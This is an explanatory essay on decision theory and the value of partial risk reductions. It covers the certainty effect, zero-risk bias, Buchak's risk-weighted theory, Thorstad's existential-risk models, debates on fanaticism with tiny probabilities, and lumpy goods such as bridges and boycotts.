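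This correction matters most when governments choose between prevention and treatment. A guardrail on a dangerous bend might lower the risk of death by one in a million for each of a million drivers, saving one life on average. An operation might save one known patient who would otherwise die. If the dead-anyway effect were the only difference, the patient would pay far more for the operation than all the drivers together would pay for the guardrail. Pratt and Zeckhauser think this effect helps explain why societies spend too much on treating a few people at high risk. They also blame politics, since small groups with a lot at stake can organise more easily.

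The "high-payment" effect works in the other direction. Someone who pays alone for a large cut in risk becomes poorer with each dollar, and so is less willing to give up the next. A community near a toxic waste dump might pay $1 million to remove a risk that would kill a tenth of a person on average, but hardly anyone facing that whole one-in-ten risk alone would pay $1 million to remove it. This effect also disappears when the public pays.

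Some people will object that the rule ignores fairness. Pratt and Zeckhauser accept that it treats two people who each face a 10% risk the same as one who faces 20% and another who faces none, and they deliberately leave out how risk is spread. Someone who shares Hansson's worry about the people living next to the polluting factory would want to take that into account, and might then have a reason to help the player with four bullets first.

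### Paying extra to reach zero

What happens to people's money after they die can't explain every case in which they favour removing the last part of a risk. Kahneman and Tversky looked for the same preference in gambles that carried no risk of death. They asked 95 people to choose between a certain 3,000 Israeli pounds and an 80% chance of 4,000. Although the gamble was worth 3,200 on average, 80% took the certain sum. When the choice was between a 25% chance of 3,000 and a 20% chance of 4,000, 65% chose the larger prize.

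Each choice is reasonable alone, but making both violates expected utility theory. If winning nothing has zero utility, then for anyone who prefers the certain 3,000, *u*(3,000) must be more than 0.8 × *u*(4,000). Dividing both sides by four shows that 0.25 × *u*(3,000) is more than 0.2 × *u*(4,000), so under the theory the same person should prefer a 25% chance of 3,000 to a 20% chance of 4,000. Kahneman and Tversky named this pattern of choices the certainty effect.

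When people chose between losses instead of gains, their preferences reversed. Given a choice between a certain loss of 3,000 and an 80% chance of losing 4,000, 92% chose the gamble. This could matter for measures such as the levee, because the council's payment for it is a certain loss. People may overvalue a measure that removes a risk and also resent a sure payment for one that only reduces it.

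Insurance provides a more direct test, since buyers already pay to avoid a risk. Wakker, Thaler and Tversky (1997), in *Probabilistic Insurance*, asked 86 Stanford students to imagine owning a house worth $125,000 with a 1 in 200 chance of a fire each year. The median student would pay up to $700 a year for full cover, but only up to $500 for an otherwise identical policy under which the company would refuse 1% of fire claims, chosen at random.

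The full policy removes the risk of an uninsured fire, while the other policy lowers it from 1 in 200 to 1 in 20,000. By the standard argument, the students would pay far more per dollar of expected loss to remove the last of the risk than to remove most of it. They would pay $500 to lower the risk to 1 in 20,000, which saves them about $619 a year on average, or about 81 cents per dollar of expected loss. They would pay another $200 to remove the remaining risk, which saves them $6.25 a year on average, or $32 per dollar.

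Other groups gave similar answers. Wakker and colleagues put a similar question about car insurance to 144 other students, who would pay $70 for the imperfect policy if the full one was worth $100 to them. They also asked 75 professional money managers about insuring an international investment, and the managers would pay $750 for the imperfect policy instead of $1,000 for the full one.

Dislike of risk, as expected utility theory describes it, doesn't explain this, even though a fire without insurance would be a disaster. Someone who dislikes risk in that way would take only about 1% off the price, because the imperfect policy gives 99% of the protection and the remaining chance of ruin is so small that even a strong fear of ruin adds little to the discount. With one standard utility function that fits the $700 answer, the price falls to $693. Wakker and colleagues tried twenty functions,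 some with an extreme dislike of risk, and the price never fell by more than 1.4%.

Wakker and colleagues think people give small probabilities too much weight, which is part of Kahneman and Tversky's theory. However, the prices were hypothetical, and some people may have been suspicious of a company that admits it will refuse valid claims. Wakker and colleagues also point out that even full insurance is incomplete, because real insurers exclude some causes of damage and occasionally go bankrupt. Buyers who insist on a policy with no chance of failure therefore cannot get one.

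A preference for eliminating a risk completely can lead to more deaths. For *Attitudes Toward Managing Hazardous Waste* (1993), Jonathan Baron, Rajeev Gowda and Howard Kunreuther gave people a questionnaire describing two waste sites, one causing eight cases of cancer a year and the other four. Two of the clean-up plans would each prevent six cases a year across both sites. Another would prevent five, including all four at the smaller site. Although this plan prevented the fewest cases, 42% of respondents ranked it above at least one of the others.

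This preference for removing one risk completely over a larger reduction overall is called zero-risk bias. Most people in the study did not show it, and some who did may have had sensible reasons, such as expecting that a clean site would no longer need inspectors. Reaching zero can bring real benefits like this, as when a disease is eradicated and nobody has to be vaccinated against it any more. But those benefits belong in the comparison as separate estimates, and they don't make the last case of cancer worse than the others.

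### Buchak's defence of certainty

The philosopher Lara Buchak thinks it can be rational to pay extra for certainty. In *Risk and Rationality* (2013), she argues that people need more than the value and likelihood of each outcome to make a choice. They must also decide how much a better chance of a good result matters compared with more protection from a bad one. Under expected utility theory, everyone must judge an option by the average utility of its outcomes, weighted by their probability. Buchak thinks people can reasonably differ on how much weight to give risk, as they differ about what they want.

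Her theory adds a function for this attitude to risk. Suppose an option leads to a good outcome worth *G* with probability *p* and otherwise to a bad outcome worth *B*. Its value is

B + w(p) · (G − B)

where *w*(*p*) is the weight that the person gives to the chance of doing better than the worst case. (Buchak uses a different letter.) If *w*(*p*) equals *p*, this is ordinary expected utility. A cautious person's weights are lower than the probabilities, except at certainty. A simple example is *w*(*p*) = *p*², which gives an even chance of the good outcome a weight of only a quarter.

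For a harm of 100 units, the two methods give these values to a ten-point cut in risk:

| Cut in the chance of harm | Gain by expected value | Gain with w(p) = p² |
|---|---|---|
| 90% to 80% | 10 | 3 |
| 60% to 50% | 10 | 9 |
| 10% to 0 | 10 | 19 |

The cautious person values cutting a risk from 10% to zero about twice as much as cutting it from 60% to 50%. She does so because she cares about having a guarantee, which only the first cut provides, though she has not misjudged any probability.

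This challenges the third step of the standard argument, which multiplies the harm by the reduction in its probability. The challenge is strong when someone chooses only once, for the reason Hansson gave about rare disasters.

But Buchak's theory doesn't support the perfect solution fallacy. As long as the weights rise with the probability, every cut in risk is worth something. With the weights in the table, a cut from 60% to 50% keeps nine-tenths of its ordinary value. A cautious council might still reject a measure that only cuts the risk from 90% to 80%, because it would value that cut at 3 units and the measure might cost 5.

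The theory also gives only limited support to people's actual choices. With the squared weights, the player with no use for money after death would still pay more to remove one bullet of four than to remove the only one. The same weights would lower the price of the imperfect fire policy by only about 1%. To justify the students' 28%, the weights would have to rise very steeply just short of certainty. The theory doesn't justify favouring the five-case plan for the waste sites either, because caution is no reason to choose a plan that, if the figures are right, leaves seven cancers a year when another would leave six.

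Critics also worry about people whose preferences change partway through a plan. Suppose someone who makes both of the popular choices in Kahneman and Tversky's gambles has a 25% chance of reaching a second round, where she can choose between a certain 3,000 and an 80% chance of 4,000. Before the first round, she would plan to go for the 4,000, because she sees the choice as a 20% chance of 4,000 against a 25% chance of 3,000. If she reaches the second round, she will want the certain 3,000 instead, even though nothing has happened that she hadn't allowed for. Someone sympathetic to Buchak can reply that the chooser should judge the plan as a whole and stick to it, but it is hard to say why she should turn down a certain 3,000 she now prefers.

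A government that protects many towns has less reason than an individual to pay extra for certainty. If it paid about twice as much to cut a town's risk from 10% to zero as to cut it from 60% to 50%, it would spare fewer towns for the same money.

### When the survivors face the same danger again

The harm a flood does can depend on how likely the flood was. If a high risk this year means a high risk next year as well, saving a town from this year's flood is worth less, because another flood will probably destroy the town soon. The first premise of the standard argument, that the harm is independent of its probability, then fails.

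The philosopher David Thorstad applied this idea to existential risks, which threaten to cause human extinction or to destroy most of humanity's potential for good. Some writers think these risks are very high. Toby Ord, for instance, puts the chance of such a catastrophe by 2100 at one in six. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad (2023) uses a series of models to argue that high estimates often make it *less* important to reduce the risk, although many people have assumed the opposite.

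He begins with a model he credits to Ord. Each century that humanity survives has the same value, *v*, and each carries the same risk of extinction, *r*. The chance of surviving the first century is 1 − *r*, the chance of surviving two is (1 − *r*)², and so on. Adding up the value of each century, multiplied by the chance of surviving it, gives

V = v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

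If the risk is 20% a century, the expected value of the future is 0.8*v*/0.2, or 4*v*. If the risk is 0.1%, the expected value is 999*v*.

Now suppose that people can cut this century's risk by a fraction *f*, without changing the risk in later centuries. The chance of surviving this century rises by *f* × *r*. Those who survive have this century's value and an expected future worth *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*, which together come to *v*/*r*. The gain is therefore

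f · r · v/r = f · v

Reducing this century's risk by a given fraction gains the same amount whether the risk is high or low. When the risk is higher, there is more to remove, but survivors can expect a correspondingly shorter future. Halving a risk of 20% raises the total from 4*v* to 4.5*v*, a gain of half of *v*, and halving a risk of 2% also gains half of *v*. Even removing this century's risk completely would gain no more than the value of one century.

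The value of a cut measured in percentage points depends even more on the starting risk. A cut of ten points is worth 0.1 × *v*/*r*. If the risk is 60% a century, cutting this century's risk to 50% is worth about 0.17*v*. If the risk is 10% a century, cutting this century's risk to zero is worth *v*, six times as much. In this model, the cut to zero is worth more only because later centuries are safer, not because reaching zero is special. The standard argument counts the two cuts as equal.

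A lasting cut is worth much more. Halving the risk in every century from 20% to 10% raises the value of the future from 4*v* to 9*v*, ten times the gain from halving it once. But Thorstad notes that even the gain from a lasting cut is limited when the starting risk is high. Cutting a 20% risk by 90% in every century would gain 45*v*. That is a large gain, but he is arguing against the claim that the best efforts to reduce these risks have *astronomical* value, far more than relieving poverty or disease.

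He also lets the value of each century grow. If it grows in proportion to the number of centuries that have passed, a 10% cut in this century's risk is worth 0.5*v* when the risk is 20% and 50*v* when it is 0.2%. If it grows in proportion to the square of that number, the figures are 4.5*v* and 49,950*v*. Growth makes survival more valuable in every case, but most of all for people who think the risk is low.

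Readers could easily misunderstand the title of a 2023 Vanderbilt University article, *Vanderbilt philosopher says optimism about existential risk is central to reducing it*. Good evidence that later centuries will be safer raises the value of surviving this one, but a hopeful attitude doesn't change any of these numbers.

### If the danger will pass

Thorstad assumes in these first models that the risk never falls by itself. Many of the people he criticises think instead that humanity is living through what the astronomer Carl Sagan called a "time of perils", in which it has powerful technology but has not yet learned to manage it. They expect the risk to drop if humanity survives this period. If they are right, people in a dangerous century have a long future to protect, and a high risk today does not make that future shorter.

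Thorstad accepts that this reply could work, and he calculates what it needs. Suppose the risk is 20% a century for *N* centuries and then falls to a lower level for good. Let *V*(safe) be the expected value of the future once the risk has fallen. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction *f* is then worth

f · v · [1 − (1 − r)ᴺ] + f · r · (1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹ · V(safe)

The first part covers the dangerous period and cannot exceed *v*. The second part can be far larger, but it shrinks quickly as the dangerous period gets longer, because humanity has to survive all of those centuries to benefit. The table gives the value of a 10% cut in this century's risk, from 20% to 18%.

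| Risk per century after the danger passes | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.9v | 0.4v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 8.3v | 2.8v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 82v | 26.9v | 3v | 0.1v |

For a partial reduction in risk to be worth much, the danger has to be short and the risk afterwards very low. Thorstad compares a person who has a 20% chance of dying on each day of one weekend with a person who has the same chance every day for a year. The first has a 64% chance of reaching Monday and a long life after it, so she should spend heavily on staying alive. The second will almost certainly die within the year whatever she does today, and would do better to enjoy the time she has.

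If the danger lasts only for the present century, the standard argument holds in full. A cut of one percentage point is then worth the same whatever the starting risk, because the survivors have the same safe future. A longer danger gives an intermediate result. The second part of the formula is largest when the risk is 1/*N*, so if the danger lasts two centuries, a higher estimate makes a given fractional cut more valuable up to a risk of 50%. If it lasts ten centuries, a higher estimate makes the cut less valuable once the risk is above 10%. Whether pessimism weakens the case for action therefore depends on how long people expect the danger to last.

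Thorstad doubts there is good evidence that a short period of danger will be followed by lasting safety. One hope is that humanity will become wiser or more united. He replies that uniting countries could make each of them care about more people, but several countries already contain at least 5% of the world's population, so unity would multiply the number of people they care about by at most twenty. He thinks the case for lasting safety needs a much larger change.

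Leopold Aschenbrenner made a more detailed argument in 2020 with an economic model in which societies spend more on safety as they grow richer, because they have more to lose and gain less from extra consumption. Risk rises for a time and then falls towards zero. Thorstad calls this one of the best arguments available, but he objects that consumption drives the risk in the model, while most pessimists fear new technologies such as engineered diseases and artificial intelligence. The model also assumes that societies spend the right amount on safety, when in reality each country would rather leave the expense to others.

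Settling other planets would protect people from an asteroid that hit the Earth, but removing every natural risk would barely change the total risk. Ord puts all natural risks at one in ten thousand over the next century, and the total at one in six. Thorstad leaves open whether advanced AI might end the danger by managing the other risks, because that possibility raises questions too large for the paper.

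His objections show that the evidence for a safe future is weak, but they do not rule one out. Suppose someone gives even a 10% chance to the danger lasting two centuries and the risk then falling to 0.01%. They should count a tenth of the 160*v* in the table, which adds 16*v* to the value of a 10% cut. The same cut would be worth only 0.1*v* if the risk stayed at 20% for ever. The expected value can therefore be high even when the evidence is weak, unless that weakness justifies a probability very close to zero. Thorstad (2024) argues in *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* that other common errors have also made published estimates too high.

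People alive today also have reason to reduce the risk for their own sake, apart from any benefit to distant centuries. Lowering the chance of extinction in their lifetimes from 20% to 10% would, on average, save one in ten of them. Thorstad grants that some efforts may be cheap enough to be worth it for the sake of living people alone. To identify them, a government would compare each effort's cost with the number of living people the effort is expected to save, much as the council compares the cost of its levee with the damage it prevents.

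## When the chance of success is very small

To compare an effort's cost with the lives it would save, a government must first estimate how much the effort changes the chance of survival. People's estimates can differ by a factor of billions. Tamlyn Hunt, who works on philosophy and neuroscience at the University of California, Santa Barbara, reports such a disagreement in *AI Safety Research Only Enables the Dangers of Runaway Superintelligence*, a Scientific American opinion article written after OpenAI's leadership crisis in November 2023.

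Hunt had been debating with Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who argues that people will never fully control an AI much more intelligent than they are. Yampolskiy still thought research might raise the chance of a controllable AI from 1% to perhaps 2%. Hunt thought a rise from one in a trillion to two in a trillion was more likely, and Yampolskiy replied that this still meant there was a chance.

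Both men described a doubling of the chance of success. But if eight billion lives depend on the research succeeding, Yampolskiy's doubling saves 80 million lives on average, and Hunt's saves 0.008 of a life. The standard argument for reducing a risk would justify an enormous effort for the first and almost none for the second.

Yampolskiy repeated his view in SciTechDaily's *Risk of Existential Catastrophe* (February 2024). He said that no possible design would let people permanently control a superintelligence, but that they could make AI safer in proportion to their efforts, "which is a lot better than doing nothing". He wanted more money for safety research and wanted governments to consider partial bans.

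Hunt also recommended action. He wanted a worldwide pause in the development of the most advanced AI, and he thought that imperfect safety research encourages companies to keep developing it. If it does, the research could do harm even if Yampolskiy's figures are right, so this objection doesn't depend on how small the chance of success is.

A figure as low as one in a trillion is hard to justify. Suppose Hunt is 99.9% sure of his reasoning and accepts that Yampolskiy's figures are right if that reasoning is wrong. He should then expect the research to raise the chance of success by about one in 100,000, or an expected 80,000 lives saved. To keep the gain near one in a trillion, he would have to put the chance of a mistake in his reasoning below about one in ten billion, and few arguments about a technology that does not yet exist deserve that much confidence.

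### Scoring effort by the odds

In 2022, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a different way to score effort. Ladish's *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* summarises Yudkowsky as thinking that humanity was very likely doomed, but that people should still maximise the logarithm of the odds of survival by aiming to "die with dignity".

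The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a 1% chance gives odds of 1 to 99. The score is the base-2 logarithm of the odds, so each doubling of the odds adds one point. The table applies this score to four improvements.

| Change in the chance of survival | Lives saved on average | Points |
|---|---|---|
| One in a trillion to two in a trillion | 0.008 | 1.00 |
| 1% to 2% | 80 million | 1.01 |
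| 50% to 51% | 80 million | 0.06 |
| 98% to 99% | 80 million | 1.01 |

Measured by this score, Hunt's doubling and Yampolskiy's are almost equal. Yudkowsky used the score mainly for psychological reasons. When the chance of success is close to zero, doubling it feels like achieving nothing and people find it hard to keep working, but they can realistically earn a point.

Yudkowsky also wanted to protect people from wishful thinking. Someone who can work only on a plan that is likely to succeed will be tempted to assume whatever the plan needs, reasoning that all is lost otherwise. If a plan depends on three such assumptions, each with an independent 10% chance of being true, the chance that all three are true is only one in a thousand. He thought that people who kept an accurate view of a bad situation would be better able to use any unexpected good luck.

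The score also shows how much work remains. Raising the chance of success above 50% takes seven doublings of the odds if the chance starts at 1%, and forty if it starts at one in a trillion.

Ladish found the slogan "dying with dignity" depressing. He did not expect it to help him maximise the log odds, even if Yudkowsky was right about the danger and right to make that the goal. People probably differ in this, and a slogan that keeps one person working may lead another to give up.

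A deeper problem with treating points as the goal is that what matters is whether people live. This makes little difference to people choosing among projects from the same starting position, since a higher chance of survival always means more points. It matters when they compare the work with something else. If Hunt's figure is right and the same effort could save one person for certain, they should save that person, even though the research would earn a full point.

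Averaging points can also mislead. Suppose one project would certainly raise the chance of survival from 1% to 2%, and another has an even chance of raising it to 3.5% or leaving it at 1%. The first scores about 1.01 points and the second averages 0.92, but the second is better because it gives humanity a 2.25% chance of survival overall, compared with 2% for the first.

Yudkowsky said that he had worked hardest when he thought the chance of survival was around 50%, because effort then made the most difference. One point raises a 50% chance to 67%, which saves 1.3 billion more lives on average. His institute, MIRI, kept working despite his pessimism. In its 2024 communications strategy, it announced that it had turned from technical research towards policy and would try to persuade the major powers to shut down the development of frontier AI.

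### From a small chance to a vast good

The figure of 0.008 counts only people alive today. If survival would also allow ten million billion people to live in the future, one chance in a trillion of bringing that about is worth 10,000 lives on average. Even on Hunt's estimate, the research would then be better than saving a thousand people for certain. Thorstad's work gives reasons to doubt such large estimates of the future, but one can always offset a smaller chance by imagining a larger future.

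Barrett (2024), in *In Defence of Moderation*, describes a donor who can support either a malaria charity that will certainly save 1,000 happy lives or research into a mythical substance that might solve all of humanity's problems. The research has one chance in a billion billion of producing a billion billion billion happy lives. Its expected value is therefore a billion lives, a million times that of the charity, but it will almost certainly achieve nothing.

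Anyone who ranks options by expected value and thinks there is no limit to how good an outcome can be has to accept that, for every sure good, some long shot is better, however unlikely it is to succeed. If the sure good has value *x* and the long shot has any probability *p* above zero of succeeding, some possible outcome is worth more than *x*/*p*, and a chance *p* of that outcome has an expected value above *x*.

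*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) reaches this conclusion without relying on expected value. A dying person has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years and works with a probability of 99.9%. He keeps offering new tickets, each giving ten times as many years as the last, with a probability of working that is 0.1% lower than the previous ticket's probability, in relative terms. Each exchange looks good. After 50,000 exchanges, the ticket is for 1 followed by 50,000 zeros years, but it has less than one chance in a billion trillion of working, and the person dies that night.

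The general argument has these steps:

1. Given any chance of a good, a slightly smaller chance of some much larger good is better.
2. If A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.
3. A series of slight reductions can take a probability from certainty to any level above zero.
4. So for any sure good, a tiny chance of some vast good is better.

The premises don't rely on expected value, so rejecting expected value isn't enough to avoid the conclusion. Switching to Buchak's theory doesn't avoid the conclusion either. With the squared weights from the earlier example, a one-in-a-billion-billion chance gets far less weight than its probability, but a large enough prize still outweighs the sure thing.

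Beckstead and Thomas call a theory "reckless" if it implies the conclusion and "timid" if it conflicts with the first premise. The third option is to reject the second premise, transitivity, so that someone could prefer each of the devil's tickets to the one before it and yet prefer the first ticket to the last. Beckstead and Thomas find all three options unattractive.

Wilkinson (2022), in *In defence of fanaticism*, accepts the conclusion, which he calls fanaticism. In his opening case, a donor must choose between saving one life for certain and funding research with a tiny chance of allowing infinitely many blissful lives in the distant future. He agrees that choosing the research seems fanatical but thinks every way of avoiding fanaticism has worse implications.

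Accepting fanaticism causes problems too. Barrett points out that, given some modest further assumptions, a fanatic must prefer any chance of an infinite good to every finite good. A fanatic who wanted to do good would have to spend all her time looking for actions that made infinite value very slightly more likely. She might hope these chances cancel out, since each action could just as easily make infinite value less likely, but Barrett thinks it would be suspiciously convenient if they cancelled exactly in every case.

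### Limits on value

Someone could reject the first premise by saying there is a limit to how good things can get. The devil's later tickets would then add almost nothing, because the prizes on the earlier ones would already be nearly as good as possible.

This may be plausible for extra years of one person's life, but it is less plausible for the number of people helped. Beckstead and Thomas object that the importance of helping people here would depend on what had happened elsewhere. If wonderful things had happened long ago in distant galaxies, the universe might already be close to the limit, and rescuing hundreds of millions of people from extreme poverty would have only trivial value.

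A limit on value can also rule out good bets. Barrett changes his example so that the research has a 90% chance of producing its billion billion billion lives. It now seems clearly better than saving 1,000, but if the world is already close enough to the limit, the theory still ranks the charity higher. The objection to the original research was its tiny chance of success, which a limit on value doesn't address.

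Timid theories face another difficulty, whether or not they limit value. Suppose a machine has a 10% chance of saving 1,000 people. An engineer can change it to have a 9.9% chance of saving 10,000 and a 0.1% chance of saving 999. That looks like a great improvement. She can then make it save 100,000 in the likelier case and 998 in the other, and continue in the same way.

After 1,000 changes, the machine has a 9.9% chance of saving a vast number of people, and in the remaining 0.1% of the original 10% it saves nobody. If each change was an improvement, the last machine is better than the first. But a timid theory could imply that a 10% chance of saving 1,000 people is at least as good as a 9.9% chance of saving any number. Its defenders would have to say which of the engineer's changes was a mistake, though each reduced the number of people saved by at most one, in a very unlikely case.

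### Ignoring very small probabilities

Since the trouble comes from tiny probabilities, some philosophers recommend ignoring them. In *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, Monton (2019) argues that people should treat very small probabilities as zero, however much is at stake. He calls this "Nicolausian discounting" because Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested it in a letter of 1714.

Its supporters disagree widely about where to put the cut-off. According to Barrett, the Comte de Buffon proposed 1 in 10,000 in 1777, the Marquis de Condorcet 1 in 144,768 in 1785, and Monton 1 in two quadrillion. Yampolskiy's one percentage point is above all three. Hunt's one in a trillion is small enough to ignore under Buffon's and Condorcet's cut-offs, but not under Monton's, which is about 2,000 times smaller than Hunt's figure.

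Ignored risks can also add up. Suppose a council uses Buffon's cut-off and faces 20,000 unrelated dangers, each with a 1 in 20,000 chance of striking this year. It would ignore them all, although the chance that at least one will strike is about 63%. Similarly, a driver who ignored the negligible chance of a fatal crash on each trip might never wear a seat belt.

The cut-off could instead apply to the whole series of trips, but someone would then have to decide which choices belong together. The answer can change depending on whether the driver considers a day, a year or a lifetime.

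Zhao, in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, also thinks people should consider each decision as part of a larger series. He argues that all but the most risk-averse would then prefer the option with the highest expected value every time. This is a good argument for taking 1% chances, because someone who takes a hundred independent ones has about a 63% chance of at least one success. It is weaker for one-in-a-trillion chances, because someone would need to take a trillion of them for about the same chance of a success.

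The proposal also needs a rule for what counts as a single possibility. In a lottery with enough tickets, each ticket's chance of winning is below the cut-off, but one of them will win. Beckstead and Thomas describe an offer of a fifty-fifty chance of ten happy years. Those years could go in countless slightly different ways, each with a tiny probability. If a person counts each way separately, she will ignore them all and see no reason to accept the offer.

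Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, lists further problems with ignoring unlikely states of the world. Someone who ignores them will not care if a small risk becomes much smaller or the harm at stake becomes much worse. If the council had left a 1 in 20,000 chance of a dam failure out of its table, it would have no reason to reduce that risk, even at almost no cost.

Beckstead and Thomas suggest a better version, though they don't accept it, which sets aside only the extreme ends of the range of results instead of every unlikely result. If the cut-off is 1 in 10,000, a person ignores a very good result when the chance of doing *at least that well* is below 1 in 10,000, and she treats very bad results the same way. She then compares the averages of what remains, using the extremes only to break ties. This solves the lottery problem, because a person's chance of at least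 ten happy years is still one half however finely she describes those years.

But the answer now depends on what would have happened anyway. Barrett's donor would ignore the research if it were the only way to reach the wonderful future. If there is also a 1% chance of reaching that future without help, the total chance is above the cut-off, so the extra one in a billion billion counts and the donor should fund the research. Barrett prefers to ignore tiny chances of *making* an enormous difference, so the donor chooses the charity in both cases.

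Barrett responds to the charge that any cut-off is arbitrary by saying that the cut-off can be vague. Nobody can say which grain of sand turns a pile into a heap, but some piles are clearly heaps. Similarly, nobody can say how many seconds a parent may look away from a child before it becomes negligent, but some lapses clearly are. On his view, the devil's argument fails for the same reason as the argument that removing one grain at a time never destroys a heap.

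This explains why a cut-off can exist even though no particular number seems right. It is less helpful to someone who has to act on a probability near the boundary. Buffon's cut-off is about 200 billion times Monton's, and many of the long shots people argue about could lie between the two.

### The argument from ancient Egypt

Wilkinson's more technical objection is that people who reject fanaticism must let their choices depend on remote events they can't affect, even events in ancient Egypt. Barrett illustrates the reasoning with numbers chosen for convenience. A sure thing saves one life, and a long shot has a 20% chance of saving 1,000. An unknown number of other lives, between zero and four, exist elsewhere whatever anyone does. The columns below show equally likely cases, and each cell gives the total number of lives.

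| Option | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lives elsewhere | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Sure thing, plus lives elsewhere | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Long shot, plus lives elsewhere | 1,000 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

Both options give an equal chance of one, two, three or four lives. In the remaining case, the sure thing gives five and the long shot gives 1,000, so the long shot is better overall. If lives elsewhere shouldn't affect the choice, the long shot must also be better without them. With more columns, the same construction works for much smaller probabilities.

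Barrett replies that fanatics can't consistently use both of these principles either. He relies on a result by the philosopher Jeffrey Sanford Russell that uses the St Petersburg game, in which someone flips a coin until it lands heads. The prize is 2 lives if that happens on the first flip, 4 on the second, 8 on the third, and so on.

Russell's example has two versions of the game, Leftie and Rightie, run by the same pointer and coin. If the pointer lands on the left, Leftie gives 2 lives and Rightie gives one of the larger prizes. If it lands on the right, they swap. Both outcomes are equally likely, so the two versions give the same chance of every prize and should be equally good.

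Adding another copy of Leftie to each makes two pairs of games. Two Lefties give 4, 8, 16 or more lives, while a Rightie and a Leftie give 6, 10, 18 or more, with the same probabilities. The second pair is better, even though it only replaces one game with another that is equally good. So if value has no limit, fanatics also have to give up either the rule about comparing chances or the rule about ignoring what they can't affect.

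This removes one argument for fanaticism but gives no positive reason to ignore small probabilities. Barrett thinks common sense already provides one. His defence does not apply to most arguments about partial measures, where the chances are larger, and it is no reason to dismiss Yampolskiy's estimate.

### The wish to make a difference oneself

Some people who prefer a safer project care less about the probability of success than about whether they personally will have helped. *On the desire to make a difference* (Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues, 2022) describes Evie, who has $1,000 to give. If she spends it on preventing human extinction, there may be one chance in a trillion trillion that her money prevents it. Giving it to a health charity has a much higher chance of doing a modest amount of good.

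People in Evie's position often choose the health charity and say it's because they dislike risk. Greaves and colleagues argue that this reason supports the choice only if they dislike risk in *the difference they make*. Someone who disliked risk in how well the world goes might be even more eager to prevent a catastrophe.

These two attitudes can lead to different choices. In an example adapted from theirs, a coin toss decides how well the world goes, and a person can do nothing, choose A or choose B.

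| Option | Value of the world if heads | Value of the world if tails |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 0 |
| A | 20 | 10 |
| B | 10 | 25 |

Option A adds 10 whichever way the coin lands. Option B adds either nothing or 25, so someone who wants to be sure of making a difference may choose A. But the world has an even chance of ending up with 10 or 20 under A, and with 10 or 25 under B, so a person who cared only about the world would choose B.

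The result can be worse when several people act on the same wish. Rio and Renzo each choose between a safe project and a risky one. Each safe project saves two lives but does some harm, say as bad as losing a tenth of a life. Each risky project saves either four lives or none, and if both men choose the risky projects, exactly one will succeed.

If both men want to be sure of helping, they may each choose the safe project. Together they save four lives and do harm equal to a fifth of a life. If they both took the risk instead, they would save four lives for certain and do no harm. Both can see that this result is better, but one of them would have to accept having saved nobody.

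Greaves and colleagues note that ignoring tiny chances of making a difference leads to very similar problems, which is awkward for Barrett's preferred view. Suppose 10,000 researchers contribute equally to Yampolskiy's gain of one percentage point. Each raises the chance of success by one in a million, which is worth 8,000 lives on average. If they all applied Buffon's or Condorcet's cut-off to their own contributions, none would do the work, and the loss would be 80 million lives on average. Monton's cut-off would not stop these researchers, but it could stop the members of a much larger group that shared a gain.

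The researchers could avoid this by asking what difference they make together. Rio and Renzo could do the same, and would then choose the risky projects. But it is hard to say why they should count only each other and not everyone else trying to help. Greaves and colleagues suspect that extending the group this way leads back to caring about how well the world goes.

Some people still want to make a difference themselves after understanding these cases. Greaves and colleagues suggest that such people may want their own lives to be more meaningful. They say this motive is not pure benevolence, though they don't claim it is always wrong. Rio may reasonably find more meaning in two lives he knows he saved than in a share of four. But if he chooses the safe project for that reason, other people suffer the extra harm so that he can be sure he helped.

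## When a partial measure is worse than none

Rio's safe project does slight harm, but the two lives it saves easily outweigh that. Other partial measures leave people worse off than if nobody had acted, which in the council's table means a higher expected loss than the baseline. The levee that would collapse at the first high water is a simple case. Most cases are harder to spot because the measure does what its supporters promised and the harm comes from somewhere else.

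### Half a bridge

A half-finished measure may be useful or as useless as half a bridge, depending on which half is done first. A levee built to half its planned height along the whole riverbank will stop small floods, but a full-height levee along half the riverbank will let water in around the end.

It can still make sense to start something before the money is there to finish it. Suppose a bridge costs 100 units and would be worth 300, and the town has only 50. If the town builds the first half, the national government might later pay for the second. Counting everyone's costs, the project loses 50 if work stops halfway and gains 200 if the bridge is finished. Starting is better than doing nothing if the chance of finishing is above 20%.

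The same reasoning applies to one person's contribution. Economists call a good "lumpy" if it arrives in large steps. *Evidence, Causality, and Collective Action* describes such goods as having critical zones, in which every contribution makes a difference and outside which none does. The expected value of contributing to a lumpy good is the chance that the contribution is decisive multiplied by the benefit.

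Suppose a town needs 100 donors to give $1,000 each for a bridge that would be worth $1 million to the town. One donor thinks the number of other donors is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 199. The chance that exactly 99 others give is 1 in 200, so her $1,000 is worth $5,000 to the town on average. But if she knows that at most 40 others will give, her money will achieve nothing.

Several philosophers have used this reasoning to argue against buying factory-farmed chicken. Alastair Norcross supposes that each American chicken eater eats 25 birds a year, and that the industry raises 250,000 fewer birds a year only when 10,000 people give up chicken. Someone who gives it up then has a 1 in 10,000 chance of triggering the cut, so on average she spares 25 birds a year, as many as she used to eat.

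Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism and the problem with the expected consequences*, objects that nobody is entitled to assume the 1 in 10,000 chance. He imagines that Richard prints 20,000 paper T-shirts at the start of every month and has always sold between 14,000 and 16,000. If Richard ever sells more than 18,000, he will print 25,000 the next month. One purchase would add one shirt on average only if it had a 1 in 5,000 chance of taking sales past 18,000.

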